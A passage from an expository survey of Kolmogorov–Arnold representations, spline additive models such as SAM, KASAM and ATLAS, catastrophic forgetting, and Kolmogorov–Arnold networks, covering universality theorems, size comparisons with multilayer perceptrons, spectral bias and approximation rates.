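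Dzhenzher later found an approximate answer for shifts of at most a known size C. The construction places the addresses more than 2C apart and makes g constant within C of each one, so a shift does not change the value that g returns for a covered point. A single g then works for all the allowed shifts, and all the functions are piecewise linear. With m grids the error is at most

(variation of f within a cube) + n/(m − n) × (largest absolute value of f)

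For two inputs and the same f as in the earlier count, 202 grids of 100 by 100 squares reduce this bound to 0.02. That takes about two million addresses, whereas a plain table of 10,000 values on a 100 by 100 grid approximates f to within 0.01. Dzhenzher could not make the representation exact by repeating the step, because the remaining error may vary faster than f, so the squares might be too large for it.

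*Kolmogorov-Arnold Stability for Discontinuous Functions* (Dzhenzher, 2026) proves that the exact result also holds for discontinuous and unbounded functions, with the same countable lists of distortions. The outer function g is then discontinuous or unbounded as well. The proof uses Zorn's lemma, which guarantees that a suitable g exists but gives no way to compute it.

Dzhenzher presents this as a guarantee of robustness for networks modelled on the theorem, but it guarantees only that a suitable outer function exists once someone knows the distortion and can replace g completely. It does not protect a trained network whose inner functions change while its outer functions stay fixed. Since the theorem now covers every function on the cube, including one with an unrelated random value at each point, the existence of a representation does not by itself help predict f at unmeasured points.

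## Spline additive models and two ways to make them universal

Kolmogorov's theorem makes sums of one-variable functions universal by nesting them, but the functions it uses are too rough to be practical. In 2022 Heinrich van Deventer and Anna Bosman, computer scientists at the University of Pretoria, started from a plain sum of spline functions and made it universal in two ways. One model nests the sums as Kolmogorov did, and the other puts them inside exponentials. They chose splines to reduce catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network trained on one task and then another often loses its ability to do the first.

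### Why local bumps limit forgetting

The plain model, SAM (spline additive model), has order 1 and uses K cubic B-splines S_i for each input:

f(x) = Σ_j Σ_i θ_ij S_i(x_j)

Training changes only the coefficients θ_ij, so a model with n inputs has nK parameters. Suppose it takes one step of gradient descent on a single data point v. Each coefficient moves in proportion to its effect on the prediction at v, so the prediction at any other point x changes in proportion to

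Σ_j Σ_i S_i(x_j) S_i(v_j)

A bump contributes to this sum only if it is positive at both x_j and v_j. With one input, two points more than a bump's width apart share no bumps, so learning at one doesn't change the fitted value at the other. For a straight line a + bx, the corresponding sum is 1 + xv, which is positive whenever x and v are, so correcting the line at one positive input moves it at all the others.

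Locality also means that the model learns nothing where it has no data. If SAM starts at zero and has many more bumps than data points, the fitted curve passes through the points and returns to zero between them.

### The cross-shaped region of interference

With two inputs, the sum is nonzero if x_1 is close to v_1 or x_2 is close to v_2. New data in a small square can therefore change the model's predictions in a cross made of a vertical and a horizontal band. Van Deventer and colleagues used 32 bumps per input, which cover 29 intervals. If both inputs of the new data lie between 0.45 and 0.55, the bumps they fall under together extend from 0.34 to 0.66 in each input. Bands of that width cover 52 percent of the unit square, although the new data occupy only 1 percent. With ten inputs, the corresponding region covers 98 percent of the cube.

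Better training cannot remove this interference entirely. Suppose the old function is additive and the new data lower it by 2 inside the small square and nowhere else. For any rectangle with one corner inside the square and three outside, the signed corner sum of the new target is 2 in absolute value, so every additive model has an error of at least 1/2 at one of the corners. In practice, SAM tends to split the drop between its two curves, lowering each by about 1 near 0.5, so its prediction at (0.5, 0.9) is about 1 too low.

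### KASAM: nested sums with a direct path

The Kolmogorov–Arnold spline additive model, KASAM, computes

f(x) = Σ_q H_q( Σ_p h_qp(x_p) ) + λ Σ_q Σ_p h_qp(x_p) + Σ_j g_j(x_j)

The first part follows Kolmogorov's formula, with splines for the inner functions h_qp and the outer functions H_q. A logistic function maps each inner sum into the range the outer spline covers. The middle part, with a fixed weight λ, is a shortcut that bypasses the outer functions to make training easier. The last part is an ordinary SAM, so the model can learn additive effects directly.

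KASAM can approximate every continuous function with 2n + 1 outer functions, but the theorem's outer functions are rough and may require an enormous number of bumps. In their tests with two inputs, van Deventer and colleagues used three outer functions rather than the five in the theorem.

### Three targets and a second task

The tests used these target functions on the unit square:

- A: cos(4πx_1)·exp(−(2x_1 − 1)²) + sin(πx_2)
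- B: 2·exp(−(10x_1 − 5)² − (10x_2 − 5)²) + sin²(10x_1 − 5) + sin²(10x_2 − 5)
- C: 1 + cos(20x_1 − 10)·cos(20x_2 − 10)

Target A is additive, B adds a narrow central peak to an additive function, and C contains a product of cosines that SAM cannot represent.

For the first task, each model trained on 10,000 noisy points from the whole square. For the second, it trained on 10,000 new points from the central square between 0.45 and 0.55, where the target was now 0. The test after the second task again covered the whole square, with the old target everywhere outside the centre, so a model with perfect memory would do as well as before.

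The comparison network had the same layers and bump-shaped activations as KASAM, but it started from random weights and trained all of them. Another version of KASAM used pseudo-rehearsal. Before the second task, it recorded its predictions at 10,000 random points across the square, then trained on an even mixture of these and the new data. The table gives mean absolute errors over 30 trials.

| Model | A, task 1 | A, task 2 | B, task 1 | B, task 2 | C, task 1 | C, task 2 |
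|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 0.040 | 0.334 | 0.092 | 0.144 | 0.430 | 0.467 |
| Ordinary network | 0.169 | 1.279 | 0.311 | 1.465 | 0.427 | 1.004 |
| KASAM | 0.042 | 0.977 | 0.042 | 0.875 | 0.042 | 0.748 |
| KASAM with pseudo-rehearsal | 0.042 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.061 | 0.042 | 0.063 |

SAM's error of 0.040 on A is as low as a model can get if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, so SAM learned A completely. (The paper gives 0.05 as the variance, but then even a perfect model would score 0.18.) On B its average error is only 0.092, but the corner argument shows that its largest error is at least 1/2, because it cannot represent the peak. On C it learned almost nothing, since a model that always predicts 1 would score about 0.43.

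The ordinary network also failed on C, although networks of its kind are universal approximators. This failure is weak evidence about standard networks, because the network's bump-shaped activations are unusual and can leave many randomly placed units inactive. In a later paper, *Distal Interference* (van Deventer and Bosman, 2024), two ReLU networks both learned a similar product of sines well.

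KASAM reached the noise level on all three targets, but none of them needs five outer functions. The peak in B is the exponential of an additive function, so one outer function is enough. C needs two, because

cos a · cos b = [cos(a + b) + cos(a − b)]/2

The experiments show that KASAM can learn simple interactions from data, but they do not test it on the difficult functions that the universality theorem also covers.

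On the second task, the ordinary network's error on C was 1.004, about the same as always predicting 0. SAM forgot the least of the models without rehearsal, but its results on B and C overstate how well it retains what it learned. It had hardly learned C. It had missed the peak of B, and the rest of that function is close to 0 in the centre, so the new data required little change. On A, which it had learned fully, its error rose from 0.040 to 0.334.

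KASAM forgot much more because the bumps of its outer functions are local in the inner sum rather than in the inputs. Two distant points can therefore have nearly the same inner sum and share coefficients. Pseudo-rehearsal prevented most of the forgetting, but Van Deventer and colleagues caution that it seems to work less well with many inputs.

### ATLAS: turning products into sums

The other route to universality uses a fixed outer function, the exponential. Van Deventer and Bosman (2022), in *ATLAS*, define the model

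A(x) = F(x) + Σ_k [exp(G_k(x)) − exp(H_k(x))]/k²

where F and all the G_k and H_k are additive models of order 1, built from splines, and k runs from 1 to M. The factors 1/k² keep the sum stable as M grows.

The proof of universality goes through polynomials:

1. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, some polynomial is as close as desired to the target function.
2. A polynomial is a sum of monomials such as −3x²y. For positive inputs, the logarithm turns the product into a sum: x²y = exp(2 log x + log y).
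3. An exponential is always positive, so a negative coefficient needs a subtraction. Since −3 = 1 − 4,

   −3x²y = exp(2 log x + log y) − exp(log 4 + 2 log x + log y)

The same works for every coefficient, because every real number is a difference of two positive numbers. Splines approximate the one-variable functions inside the exponentials, and on a bounded range, a small error in the exponent causes only a small error in the result.

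The restriction to positive inputs is mild, since one can shift the inputs first. Van Deventer and Bosman removed the restriction in the 2024 paper with a different proof. Plain additive models fail only one Stone–Weierstrass condition, closure under multiplication. Exponentials of additive functions meet it because exp(G)·exp(H) = exp(G + H), and G + H is also additive.

The model constructed in the proof can be very large. There are 3,003 monomials of degree at most 5 in 10 variables. The constant and the 50 powers of single variables fit into F. Each of the remaining 2,952 monomials needs a pair of exponentials, with ten curves per exponential. At 64 bumps per curve, the model has about 3.8 million coefficients, whereas the polynomial has 3,003. With 100 inputs, the number of monomials rises to 97 million. Higher accuracy may require a higher degree. For a fixed M, the size of ATLAS grows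 only linearly with the number of inputs, but the theorem does not limit the M that a given target needs.

ATLAS keeps SAM's form of locality because its exponential has no trainable coefficients, and every trainable coefficient belongs to a bump in one of the original inputs. Training at one point therefore leaves the prediction at another point unchanged if the two differ by more than a bump's width in every input. If they are close in even one input, the prediction can change.

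ATLAS can add detail without losing this property by training four bumps per curve, freezing their coefficients and then adding eight narrower bumps that start at zero. Each later round doubles the number again, and only the narrowest bumps train at any time. In van Deventer and Bosman's tests with one, two and eight inputs, a version that could also change the wide bumps changed more outside the region with new data than this model did. The tests did not include an ordinary network.

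They also estimated the average damage. Suppose the new data raise the target by 1 in a cube of width δ, and each of the n inputs contributes equally to the model's response. The expected error outside the cube is then about

δ − δ^n

For δ = 0.1, this is 0.09 with two inputs and almost 0.1 with eight. But with eight inputs the cube is only a hundred-millionth of the space, so making the model correct in that tiny region leaves an average error of 0.1 nearly everywhere else. Van Deventer and Bosman say the formula is consistent with some of their results and needs further study.

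### How many products a function needs

The exponential of an additive function is a product of one-variable functions:

exp(g_1(x_1) + … + g_d(x_d)) = e^(g_1(x_1)) · … · e^(g_d(x_d))

ATLAS therefore belongs to an older family, the sums of separable functions. Beylkin, Garcke and Mohlenkamp, in *Multivariate Regression and Machine Learning with Sums of Separable Functions*, study models of the form

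g(x) = Σ_l s_l · g_l1(x_1) · g_l2(x_2) · … · g_ld(x_d)

with r products in total. They learn the factors from data instead of choosing them from a fixed list, which can greatly reduce the number of products. For example, (1 + x_1)(1 + x_2)…(1 + x_10) is a single product, but it expands into 1,024 monomials.

A less obvious case is sin(x_1 + … + x_d). Repeated use of the school formula for sin(a + b) gives 2^(d−1) products. Beylkin and colleagues found an identity with only d:

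sin(Σ_j x_j) = Σ_j sin(x_j) · Π_{k≠j} sin(x_k + α_k − α_j)/sin(α_k − α_j)

The α_j can be any numbers for which no denominator is zero. With ten inputs, this reduces 512 products to 10, and complex exponentials reduce them to two. An additive model also needs only two products, up to an error that shrinks with h:

Σ_j φ_j(x_j) ≈ [Π_j (1 + hφ_j(x_j)) − Π_j (1 − hφ_j(x_j))]/(2h)

When the factors are e^(hφ_j) and e^(−hφ_j), this becomes a difference of two exponentials. ATLAS could therefore approximate additive functions without F, but including F avoids subtracting two nearly equal numbers.

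These savings do not all carry over to ATLAS, whose factors must be positive. For two factors the restriction costs little. The product in target C is

cos a · cos b = (2 + cos a)(2 + cos b) − 2 cos a − 2 cos b − 4

so one exponential and the additive part F represent it exactly. The same trick with d factors leaves lower-order products to cancel, and takes up to 2^d − d − 1 exponentials. That is 4 for three factors and 1,013 for ten, although a cleverer choice may need fewer.

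Beylkin and colleagues knew of no useful theorem on how many products a general class of functions needs, so they relied on experiments. Their algorithm fits the factors for one input at a time by ordinary least squares, holding the factors for all other inputs fixed. The computation time grows linearly with the number of inputs and data points, and roughly with the square of r. The error never increases between steps, but the algorithm can get stuck at a local minimum.

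A standard test function by Jerome Friedman has ten inputs, of which only five matter:

10 sin(πx_1x_2) + 20(x_3 − 0.5)² + 10x_4 + 5x_5

With 20,000 noise-free points and cubic polynomials as factors, one product explained 91 percent of the variance and four explained 99.95 percent. With 200 noisy points, the method had a mean squared error of 2.44, including 1 from the noise. The best of ten competing methods, an additive spline model, had an error of 3.22. It beat the more flexible competitors despite the interaction between x_1 and x_2, as one might expect with so few samples.

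The better of two versions ranked second by median error on five of six real data sets and sixth of nine on the other. So a small number of products can be enough for real data, though six data sets are too few to say how often.

Each product is fairly easy to interpret on its own. If its factors are positive, it is an additive model with a logarithmic link. A sum of products is harder to interpret, because large terms can cancel. The curves in ATLAS are also not unique, because different pairs of terms can have the same difference, just as 1 − 4 and 2 − 5 both equal −3. The version that van Deventer and Bosman tested with eight inputs has 168 curves.

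### How large a model without interference must be

The cross-shaped interference raises the question of whether a better design could avoid it. Van Deventer and Bosman answered this in 2024 with a theorem about models that meet two conditions:

- The model is trainable everywhere, meaning that at every input at least one parameter affects the prediction.
- A gradient step at one point has no effect on any point that differs from it by more than δ in at least one input. (The theorem treats the effect to first order, which is accurate for small steps.)

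The number of parameters such a model needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The proof uses a grid of points spaced slightly more than δ apart. For each point, a vector lists how strongly each parameter affects the prediction there. These vectors are nonzero by the first condition and perpendicular to each other by the second. If the model has P parameters, the vectors have P dimensions, so at most P of them can be nonzero and mutually perpendicular. The model therefore needs at least one parameter per grid point. With δ = 0.1, that means at least 100 parameters for two inputs, 10^10 for ten and 10^20 for twenty, as many as the full grid of B-splines needed.

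The theorem does not assume universality, so it also applies to models that cannot approximate every function. A lookup table, which stores a separate value for each cell of a grid, satisfies both conditions and becomes universal as its cells shrink. It needs about (1/δ)^n cells, so a model can be universal, trainable everywhere and free of distant interference if its size grows exponentially with n. The theorem rules out slower growth. Smaller models may still avoid severe forgetting, because the theorem requires the distant change to be exactly zero, and a small change may do no harm. The theorem also does not cover training that revisits old data or predictions.

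SAM and ATLAS avoid growing exponentially with the number of inputs because they protect what they have learned only at points that differ from the new training point in every input. Van Deventer and Bosman tested whether this is enough by dividing the unit square into a 4 by 4 grid of patches and training models on sin(4πx_1)·sin(4πx_2), one patch after another. ABEL-Spline, a slightly revised version of ATLAS, and the ReLU networks retained what they had learned on only about the last two patches, while a lookup table with 400 cells retained all of them.

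The cross explains the result for ABEL-Spline. A patch is safe from being overwritten only if no later patch lies in the same row or column. In a random order, an average of 2.3 of the 16 patches meet this condition. In a separate measurement, one training step on a single point changed the deep ReLU network 9 times as much as ABEL-Spline, and the wide one 55 times as much, but ABEL-Spline's smaller changes did not prevent forgetting over thousands of steps.

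With pseudo-rehearsal, both ABEL-Spline and the ReLU networks learned all 16 patches. Van Deventer and Bosman conjecture that any model of manageable size trained by gradient descent needs help of this kind. They also suggest a compromise, a sum of small tables such as g(x_1, x_2) + h(x_3, x_4, x_5). With ten cells per input, this needs 1,100 cells, compared with 100,000 for a single table over all five inputs, but two points can still interfere if they agree in x_1 and x_2.

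*ExSpliNet* (Fakhoury, Fakhoury and Speleers, 2022) makes a similar compromise for accuracy. It avoids a full grid of B-splines by computing a few additive functions of all the inputs and feeding these into a low-dimensional spline surface.

### Forgetting in larger spline networks

Later researchers looked for the benefits of locality in Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which stack several layers of spline sums. In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Rahman, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small KANs to add one to a digit, then two, and so on. Forgetting between two tasks was roughly proportional to the overlap between the input ranges on which a spline was active in each. Narrower bumps reduced forgetting. After the second task, the error on the first rose by 0.46 with ten intervals per spline and by 0.32 with twenty.

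The advantage was less reliable on images. Rahman and colleagues replaced the multilayer perceptrons inside an image classifier with KAN layers. The KAN version remembered earlier classes better on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, but worse on the more complex Tiny-ImageNet. *KAC* (2025) reports that forgetting increased when a single KAN layer replaced the final linear layer of a classifier. It attributes this to one layer of splines fitting data with many inputs poorly, which prevents the classifier from benefiting from the splines' locality.

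*KAN-CL* (Cheon, 2026) protects individual spline coefficients by recording how much each one mattered after each task and penalising changes to the important ones. Forgetting fell by 88 percent on CIFAR-10 and 93 percent on CIFAR-100, compared with a baseline that used a KAN only for the final classification. The full method also protects the convolutional network that supplies the KAN's inputs, so the splines probably account for only part of the reduction. A measure of interference between tasks was 6 to 18 percent lower in the KAN than in a multilayer perceptron of matching size.

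## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks: which edge functions make them universal

Kolmogorov's theorem nests sums of one-variable functions only once, but this requires very rough functions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *KAN* to nest such sums as often as needed, hoping that smooth functions would then be enough. They called the result a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN).

A KAN is a stack of layers. A layer with n inputs and m outputs has nm learnable one-variable functions, one on each connection. These are the edge functions φ_qp, and output q of the layer is

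y_q = φ_q1(x_1) + φ_q2(x_2) + … + φ_qn(x_n)

The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), each connection multiplies by a number and each node applies a fixed curve. In a KAN the curves sit on the connections, and the nodes only add. Liu and colleagues use edge functions of the form

φ(t) = w_b · t/(1 + e^(−t)) + w_s · Σ_i c_i B_i(t)

The first part is the SiLU, a fixed smooth curve similar to the ReLU. The second is a cubic spline. Training adjusts w_b, w_s and the coefficients c_i. A cubic spline on G intervals has G + 3 coefficients, so with G = 5 a KAN has at least eight times as many parameters as an MLP of the same shape. It has to make up for this by using fewer nodes.

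The values at hidden nodes drift during training, and each spline works only within its grid, so the program keeps moving the grids to cover the values that occur. It can also refine a trained network by replacing each spline with one that has more knots, fitted to the old one, and then continuing to train.

Stephen Lane and colleagues had already built B-splines into multilayer perceptrons by 1991, and Igelnik and Parikh's 2003 network had the two layers of Kolmogorov's formula, with trainable cubic splines in both. Liu and colleagues added arbitrary width and depth. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress that a KAN is not a realisation of the theorem. Its inner functions are smooth and depend on the target, and nothing forces their sums to take different values on different regions of the input.

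With no hidden layer and one output, a KAN computes φ_1(x_1) + … + φ_n(x_n). This is an additive model of order 1, the same as SAM apart from the SiLU terms, so it differs from xy by at least 1/4 somewhere on the unit square. A KAN with one hidden layer of two nodes can represent xy exactly. *Singularity Formation* (Wang, 2026) describes a KAN that learned to compute x + y at one hidden node and x² + y² at the other. These give the product because xy = (x + y)²/2 − (x² + y²)/2.

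### Straight lines and one fixed curve

Liu and colleagues proved that if a target function has an exact KAN representation with smooth edge functions, spline KANs approach it as their grids become finer. This does not prove that KANs are universal approximators, because a continuous function may not have such a representation. Kolmogorov's theorem does prove universality, but only if the edge functions can be as rough as necessary.

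Ismailov (2026), in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for universality of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks*, asked how little variety the edge functions need. Suppose every edge function is either affine, meaning a straight line at + b, or equal to one fixed continuous function σ. The straight lines can have any slope and height, but σ has nothing to adjust. Whether these networks are universal depends on σ and on the number of hidden layers:

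| Fixed function σ | Two hidden layers | Any number of hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | No | No |
| Polynomial of degree 2 or more, such as t² | No | Yes |
| Not a polynomial, such as sin t or the ReLU | Yes | Yes |

The first row is clear, since sums and compositions of affine functions are affine. The other two rows need different proofs.

### Copying a network with one hidden layer

If σ is not a polynomial, sums of terms c·σ(w·x + b) are universal by the theorem of Leshno and colleagues. Ismailov shows that a KAN with two hidden layers can copy any such sum exactly. Take the single term 3σ(2x − y + 1):

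1. The edges into a node of the first hidden layer carry the functions 2t + 1 for x and −t for y. The node adds them and gets 2x − y + 1.
2. The edge from this node to its partner in the second hidden layer carries σ. All other edges into the partner carry the zero function, which is affine.
3. The edge from the partner to the output carries 3t.

A sum of N terms uses N such chains side by side. The last step needs its own layer only because σ has a fixed height. If edges may also carry multiples of σ, the edge to the output can be 3σ(t), and one hidden layer is enough.

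The copy is wasteful. For two inputs and 100 terms, the original network has 400 parameters, while the copy has 10,300 edges, of which 9,900 carry the zero function and only 100 carry σ.

### From a polynomial to squares and products

When σ is a polynomial, copying an MLP does not help, because one-hidden-layer networks with polynomial activations are not universal. Ismailov instead builds multiplication.

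1. Repeated differences turn σ into a quadratic. For σ(t) = t³, one difference is enough: σ(t + 1) − σ(t) = 3t² + 3t + 1. For t⁴ it takes two, and σ(t + 2) − 2σ(t + 1) + σ(t) = 12t² + 24t + 14. In general, a polynomial of degree d takes d − 2 differences.
2. Subtracting the linear part and rescaling leaves t². All of these steps use only shifts, multiples and sums, which affine edges provide.
3. Squares give products. If two subnetworks compute f and g, then fg = [(f + g)² − f² − g²]/2.
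4. Starting from the inputs and constants, products and sums give every polynomial exactly, and polynomials are universal.

To combine f and g, the proof places their subnetworks side by side, with zero functions on all edges between them. If one is shallower, the proof adds layers that pass its value along unchanged until the depths match.

This construction needs more layers as the degree of the polynomial rises, and extra width cannot replace them. Suppose σ(t) = t². Each set of edges can at most double the degree, so a network with two hidden layers, which has three sets of edges, always computes a polynomial of degree at most 8. The function cos(9πx_1) alternates between 1 and −1 at the ten points x_1 = 0, 1/9, 2/9, …, 1. Any approximation to it with error below 1 must therefore change sign at least nine times as x_1 goes from 0 to 1 with the other coordinates fixed. A nonzero polynomial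 of degree at most 8 in x_1 has at most eight zeros, so every such network has an error of at least 1, no better than the constant 0. A third hidden layer raises the limit on the degree to 16, but the same argument then applies to a cosine of higher frequency.

### Five straight lines are enough

Even the supply of straight lines can be finite. If σ is not a polynomial, Ismailov proves that deep KANs remain universal with only five affine functions:

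0, 1, t, −t and t/2

The zero function switches off a connection, and the function t copies a value. Halving and adding produce all the other weights, either exactly or as closely as desired. To multiply by 5/8, for example, a network halves a value three times, makes five copies and adds them. To multiply by about 0.7, it can halve the value ten times and add 717 copies, which gives a weight of 717/1,024, within 0.0003 of 0.7. Since the output of an MLP changes continuously with its weights, approximating the weights closely enough also approximates the output as closely as desired.

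Including σ, there are six edge functions, none of which has an adjustable parameter. Networks that approximate different targets can therefore differ only in the number of nodes and their connections, which encode the information that an ordinary network stores in its weights.

For a polynomial σ of degree 2 or more, a finite set of affine functions is also enough, but the set in the proof depends on σ. Ismailov leaves open whether one finite set works for every σ that is not affine, and whether fewer than five affine functions are enough when σ is not a polynomial.

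### Splines with fixed knots

Liu and colleagues' edge functions include all straight lines and many curves, so their networks are universal. Ismailov points out that this holds even if the degree of the splines and the positions of the knots are fixed in advance. A single interior knot is enough, so universality never requires a finer grid.

Ismailov attributes the power of such networks to their depth, but width can also provide it. A spline whose formula changes at a knot is not a polynomial, and any multiple of it is a spline on the same knots. By the copying argument, one hidden layer is therefore enough if it can have any number of nodes.

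A KAN can use extra nodes instead of extra knots. If its edge functions are piecewise linear with one knot each, it can reproduce the earlier 20-unit ReLU network for xy with 20 hidden nodes and 60 edges. If they have enough knots, or quadratic pieces, two hidden nodes and six edges are enough for xy.

### Converting between KANs and MLPs

In *On the Expressiveness and Spectral Bias of KANs*, Wang, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared the sizes of MLPs with the activation max(0, z)^k and KANs with splines of degree k. When k = 1, the MLPs use the ordinary ReLU and the KANs use piecewise linear edge functions.

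Any such MLP converts exactly into a KAN of the same width and at most twice the depth. Each MLP layer becomes two KAN layers, one for the linear combinations and one for the activation. Simple splines suffice for both, since they only need to represent linear functions and the ReLU, which has a single kink. For k = 1, the KAN has about six coefficients per MLP weight, and this factor does not grow with network size.

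In the other direction, a spline is a weighted sum of units max(0, z)^k, one for each knot. With G intervals this takes G + 2k + 1 units per edge, counting the extra knots beyond the ends of the grid. A KAN layer of width W has W² edges, so the MLP needs a hidden layer of (G + 2k + 1)W² units. The conversion leaves out the SiLU terms, which such an MLP can approximate but not reproduce exactly.

Wang and colleagues describe the increase in parameters from a KAN to an MLP as a factor proportional to the grid size G. That is right for a fixed width W, but they count on the order of GW² parameters per layer for the KAN and G²W⁴ for the MLP, so the factor also grows with the square of the width. For cubic splines with G = 10 and W = 5, a KAN layer has 25 edges and 325 spline coefficients. The matching MLP hidden layer has 425 units, and two consecutive layers of that size are connected by about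 181,000 weights.

Much of this gap comes from connecting every unit to every other. A single edge function on its own needs 17 units with three numbers each, or 51 numbers instead of 13. An MLP that could omit connections and add up values in separate layers would stay much closer to the KAN in size. Wang and colleagues do not know whether a deeper MLP could use fewer parameters than their construction. The result suggests that KANs with fine grids represent some functions with fewer parameters than MLPs, but it does not prove that those functions require a large MLP.

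### Slow and fast waves

Two networks that can represent the same functions may still learn them differently. MLPs trained by gradient descent usually fit the slowly varying part of a target function first and its fast oscillations much later, a tendency called spectral bias.

Wang and colleagues analysed a KAN with no hidden layer. Its output is linear in the spline coefficients, so the squared error is quadratic in them. Gradient descent reduces the error along certain fixed directions, each at its own speed. They proved that for d inputs and one output, the fastest speed is at most C·d times the slowest, where C depends only on the degree of the splines and not on the number of knots. The theorem leaves out d − 1 directions that only shift constants between edge functions and so don't change any prediction.

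In such a model, a fast wave is a pattern of coefficients that alternates from one bump to the next. For cubic splines with one input and many evenly spaced knots, this pattern shrinks about 19 times more slowly than a constant one, however fine the grid is. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer of n units, this ratio grows like n⁴, so going from 10 to 100 units increases it 10,000-fold.

The theorem covers only the additive model, which is not universal. For deeper KANs, the evidence comes from experiments. In one, the target was a sum of ten sine waves with 5 to 50 cycles, sampled at 200 points. KANs with enough depth and fine enough grids learned all ten waves at nearly the same time within 8,000 training steps, whereas deep and wide MLPs still had trouble with the highest-frequency waves after 80,000 steps.

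Learning fast variation early can be a disadvantage when data are noisy, because noise also varies quickly from one data point to the next, and a network that is slow to fit such variation is partly protected from it. On random functions of two to four inputs, MLPs reached a lower training error than KANs when the function was smooth and a higher one when it was rough. But the KANs also overfitted more on the hardest functions, with much larger errors on test points than on training points. Ten times as much data reduced the overfitting. Lower spectral bias is therefore most useful when exact values can be computed, as in solving differential equations, and less useful with a small, noisy dataset.

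### Finding a network that people can read

None of Ismailov's theorems bounds the size of the network, and theorems of this kind don't guarantee that training will find a good one. Mukherjee and Talukdar note that no one has yet rigorously compared KANs and MLPs by approximation rate and number of parameters.

Liu and colleagues trained a KAN with five hidden nodes on 1,000 values of exp(sin(πx) + y²). Refining the grids kept lowering the training error, but the test error was lowest at about 50 intervals, where the network's 15 edges had roughly as many coefficients in total as there were data points. Finer grids raised the test error. With 1,000 grid points, the optimiser stopped making progress even on the training data. A KAN with a single hidden node, which is all this function needs, reached a lower test error.

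The number of layers also matters. Wang describes a test on a rescaled version of exp( sin(x_1² + x_2²) + sin(x_3² + x_4²) ), the earlier example of a function that may need three layers of smooth functions. A KAN that matched this structure, with hidden layers of two nodes and one node, learned smooth edge functions from 3,000 points. A KAN with one hidden layer of nine nodes, the number in Kolmogorov's theorem, learned strongly oscillating curves on some edges, had larger errors and began to overfit on fine grids. One example does not show how often extra layers help, and Wang leaves open whether smooth representations exist for general tasks and whether training finds them.

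To make a KAN readable, Liu and colleagues start with more nodes than they expect to need and train with two penalties, one on the average size of each edge function and one that favours concentrating that size on a few edges. They then delete nodes whose incoming or outgoing edge functions are all close to zero. For exp(sin(πx) + y²), this removes four of the five hidden nodes and leaves three edge functions, which a person can recognise as a sine, a parabola and an exponential. After these are replaced with formulas and the remaining constants are trained, the program prints the correct expression.

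KANs have been tested on data about knots, which mathematicians describe by numbers called invariants. A KAN with one hidden node predicted one invariant, the signature, from 17 others. It was right 81.6 percent of the time with about 200 parameters, while a DeepMind MLP with about 300,000 had reached 78 percent. A plot of the KAN showed that its prediction depended mostly on one of the 17 inputs. Because it has one hidden node, this KAN is an order-1 additive model whose sum feeds a separate curve for each possible signature. It is as easy to read as other additive models with a link function, but that is little evidence about how readable larger KANs are.

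In larger networks, reading one curve on its own can be misleading. For a fixed y, the product xy is linear in x. But a KAN that computes xy as half the difference between (x + y)² and x² + y² has a parabola on one of the edges leaving x, which is cancelled only when the next layer squares x + y. For positive inputs, another KAN can make the same predictions with logarithms on the edges leaving x. A KAN with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of ten nodes each and one output has 310 curves, and 110 of them are functions of hidden-node values rather than measured inputs.

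## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks and the curse of dimensionality: theorems and tests

Universality puts no limit on how large a KAN has to be. Liu and colleagues also proved a rate, for targets that have an exact KAN representation with smooth edge functions. If these functions have k + 1 continuous derivatives, replacing each of them with a spline of degree k on G intervals gives a largest error of at most

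C·G^(−(k+1))

where C does not depend on G. Cubic splines have k = 3, which gives the same exponent of 4 as for a single curve.

The proof replaces the layers with spline approximations one at a time. Each replacement introduces a one-variable spline error, which the smooth layers above magnify by at most a constant factor, and these errors add up across layers. In a network of fixed shape, the number of parameters P grows in proportion to G, so the error falls as P^(−4). For a general function of d inputs with the same smoothness, the error of splines on a full grid falls only as P^(−4/d).

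### Five functions with known formulas

Liu and colleagues tested the rate on five functions that they knew to have smooth KAN representations.

| Target | Inputs | Nodes per layer |
|---|---|---|
| J_0(20x), a Bessel function | 1 | 1, 1 |
| exp(sin(πx) + y²) | 2 | 2, 1, 1 |
| xy | 2 | 2, 2, 1 |
| exp of the average of sin²(πx_i/2) | 100 | 100, 1, 1 |
| exp(½[sin(π(x_1² + x_2²)) + sin(π(x_3² + x_4²))]) | 4 | 4, 4, 2, 1 |

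They refined the KANs' grids in stages from 3 to 1,000 intervals and trained MLPs of various sizes with the same optimiser. The KANs' test errors came close to the P^(−4) line, while the MLPs' errors fell more slowly and soon levelled off. But on exp(sin(πx) + y²), the KANs' root-mean-square error fell only roughly like G^(−3), because a few points, probably near the edge of the domain, had much larger errors than the rest. The median error came closer to G^(−4).

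These KANs started with the right shape, which an analyst normally does not know. Liu and colleagues also tested KANs on 15 special functions from mathematics and physics without knowing a representation in advance. KANs again had lower errors than MLPs with the same number of parameters. For a Jacobi elliptic function, the best KAN had an error of 0.00013 and the best MLP 0.00065. That function has only two inputs, so this comparison does not test KANs in high dimensions.

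### The exponent and the constant

The constant C depends on the target and its representation, and therefore on the number of inputs. Liu and colleagues left this dependence for later work. In a talk, Wang, Siegel and colleagues wrote the error as P^(−(k+1)) times a polynomial in the number of inputs. The 100-input target in the table fits this form. Its KAN has 101 edges, so P is about 101·G, and an error of G^(−4) is about 10^8·P^(−4).

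However, a polynomial factor requires a representation of moderate size. The formula that writes xyz as a sum of cubes extends to a product of d inputs with 2^(d−1) terms, each a smooth function of a sum. This is a valid KAN representation with one hidden layer, but with 100 inputs it needs about 6 × 10^29 hidden nodes. A deeper KAN can multiply the inputs in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 99 products with two hidden nodes each. The theorem gives both representations the exponent 4.

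The other restriction is the assumption that a smooth representation exists. Liu and colleagues wrote that KANs beat the curse of dimensionality, but they acknowledged that no method can do so on general Sobolev spaces. The review *KAT to KANs* (2024) omits that qualification and credits KANs with "true freedom from the curse of dimensionality".

### Multilayer perceptrons matched to a tree

Eight years before KANs, Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Learning Functions*, had shown that MLPs can avoid the curse on targets with a suitable structure. They considered functions that combine the inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, as in

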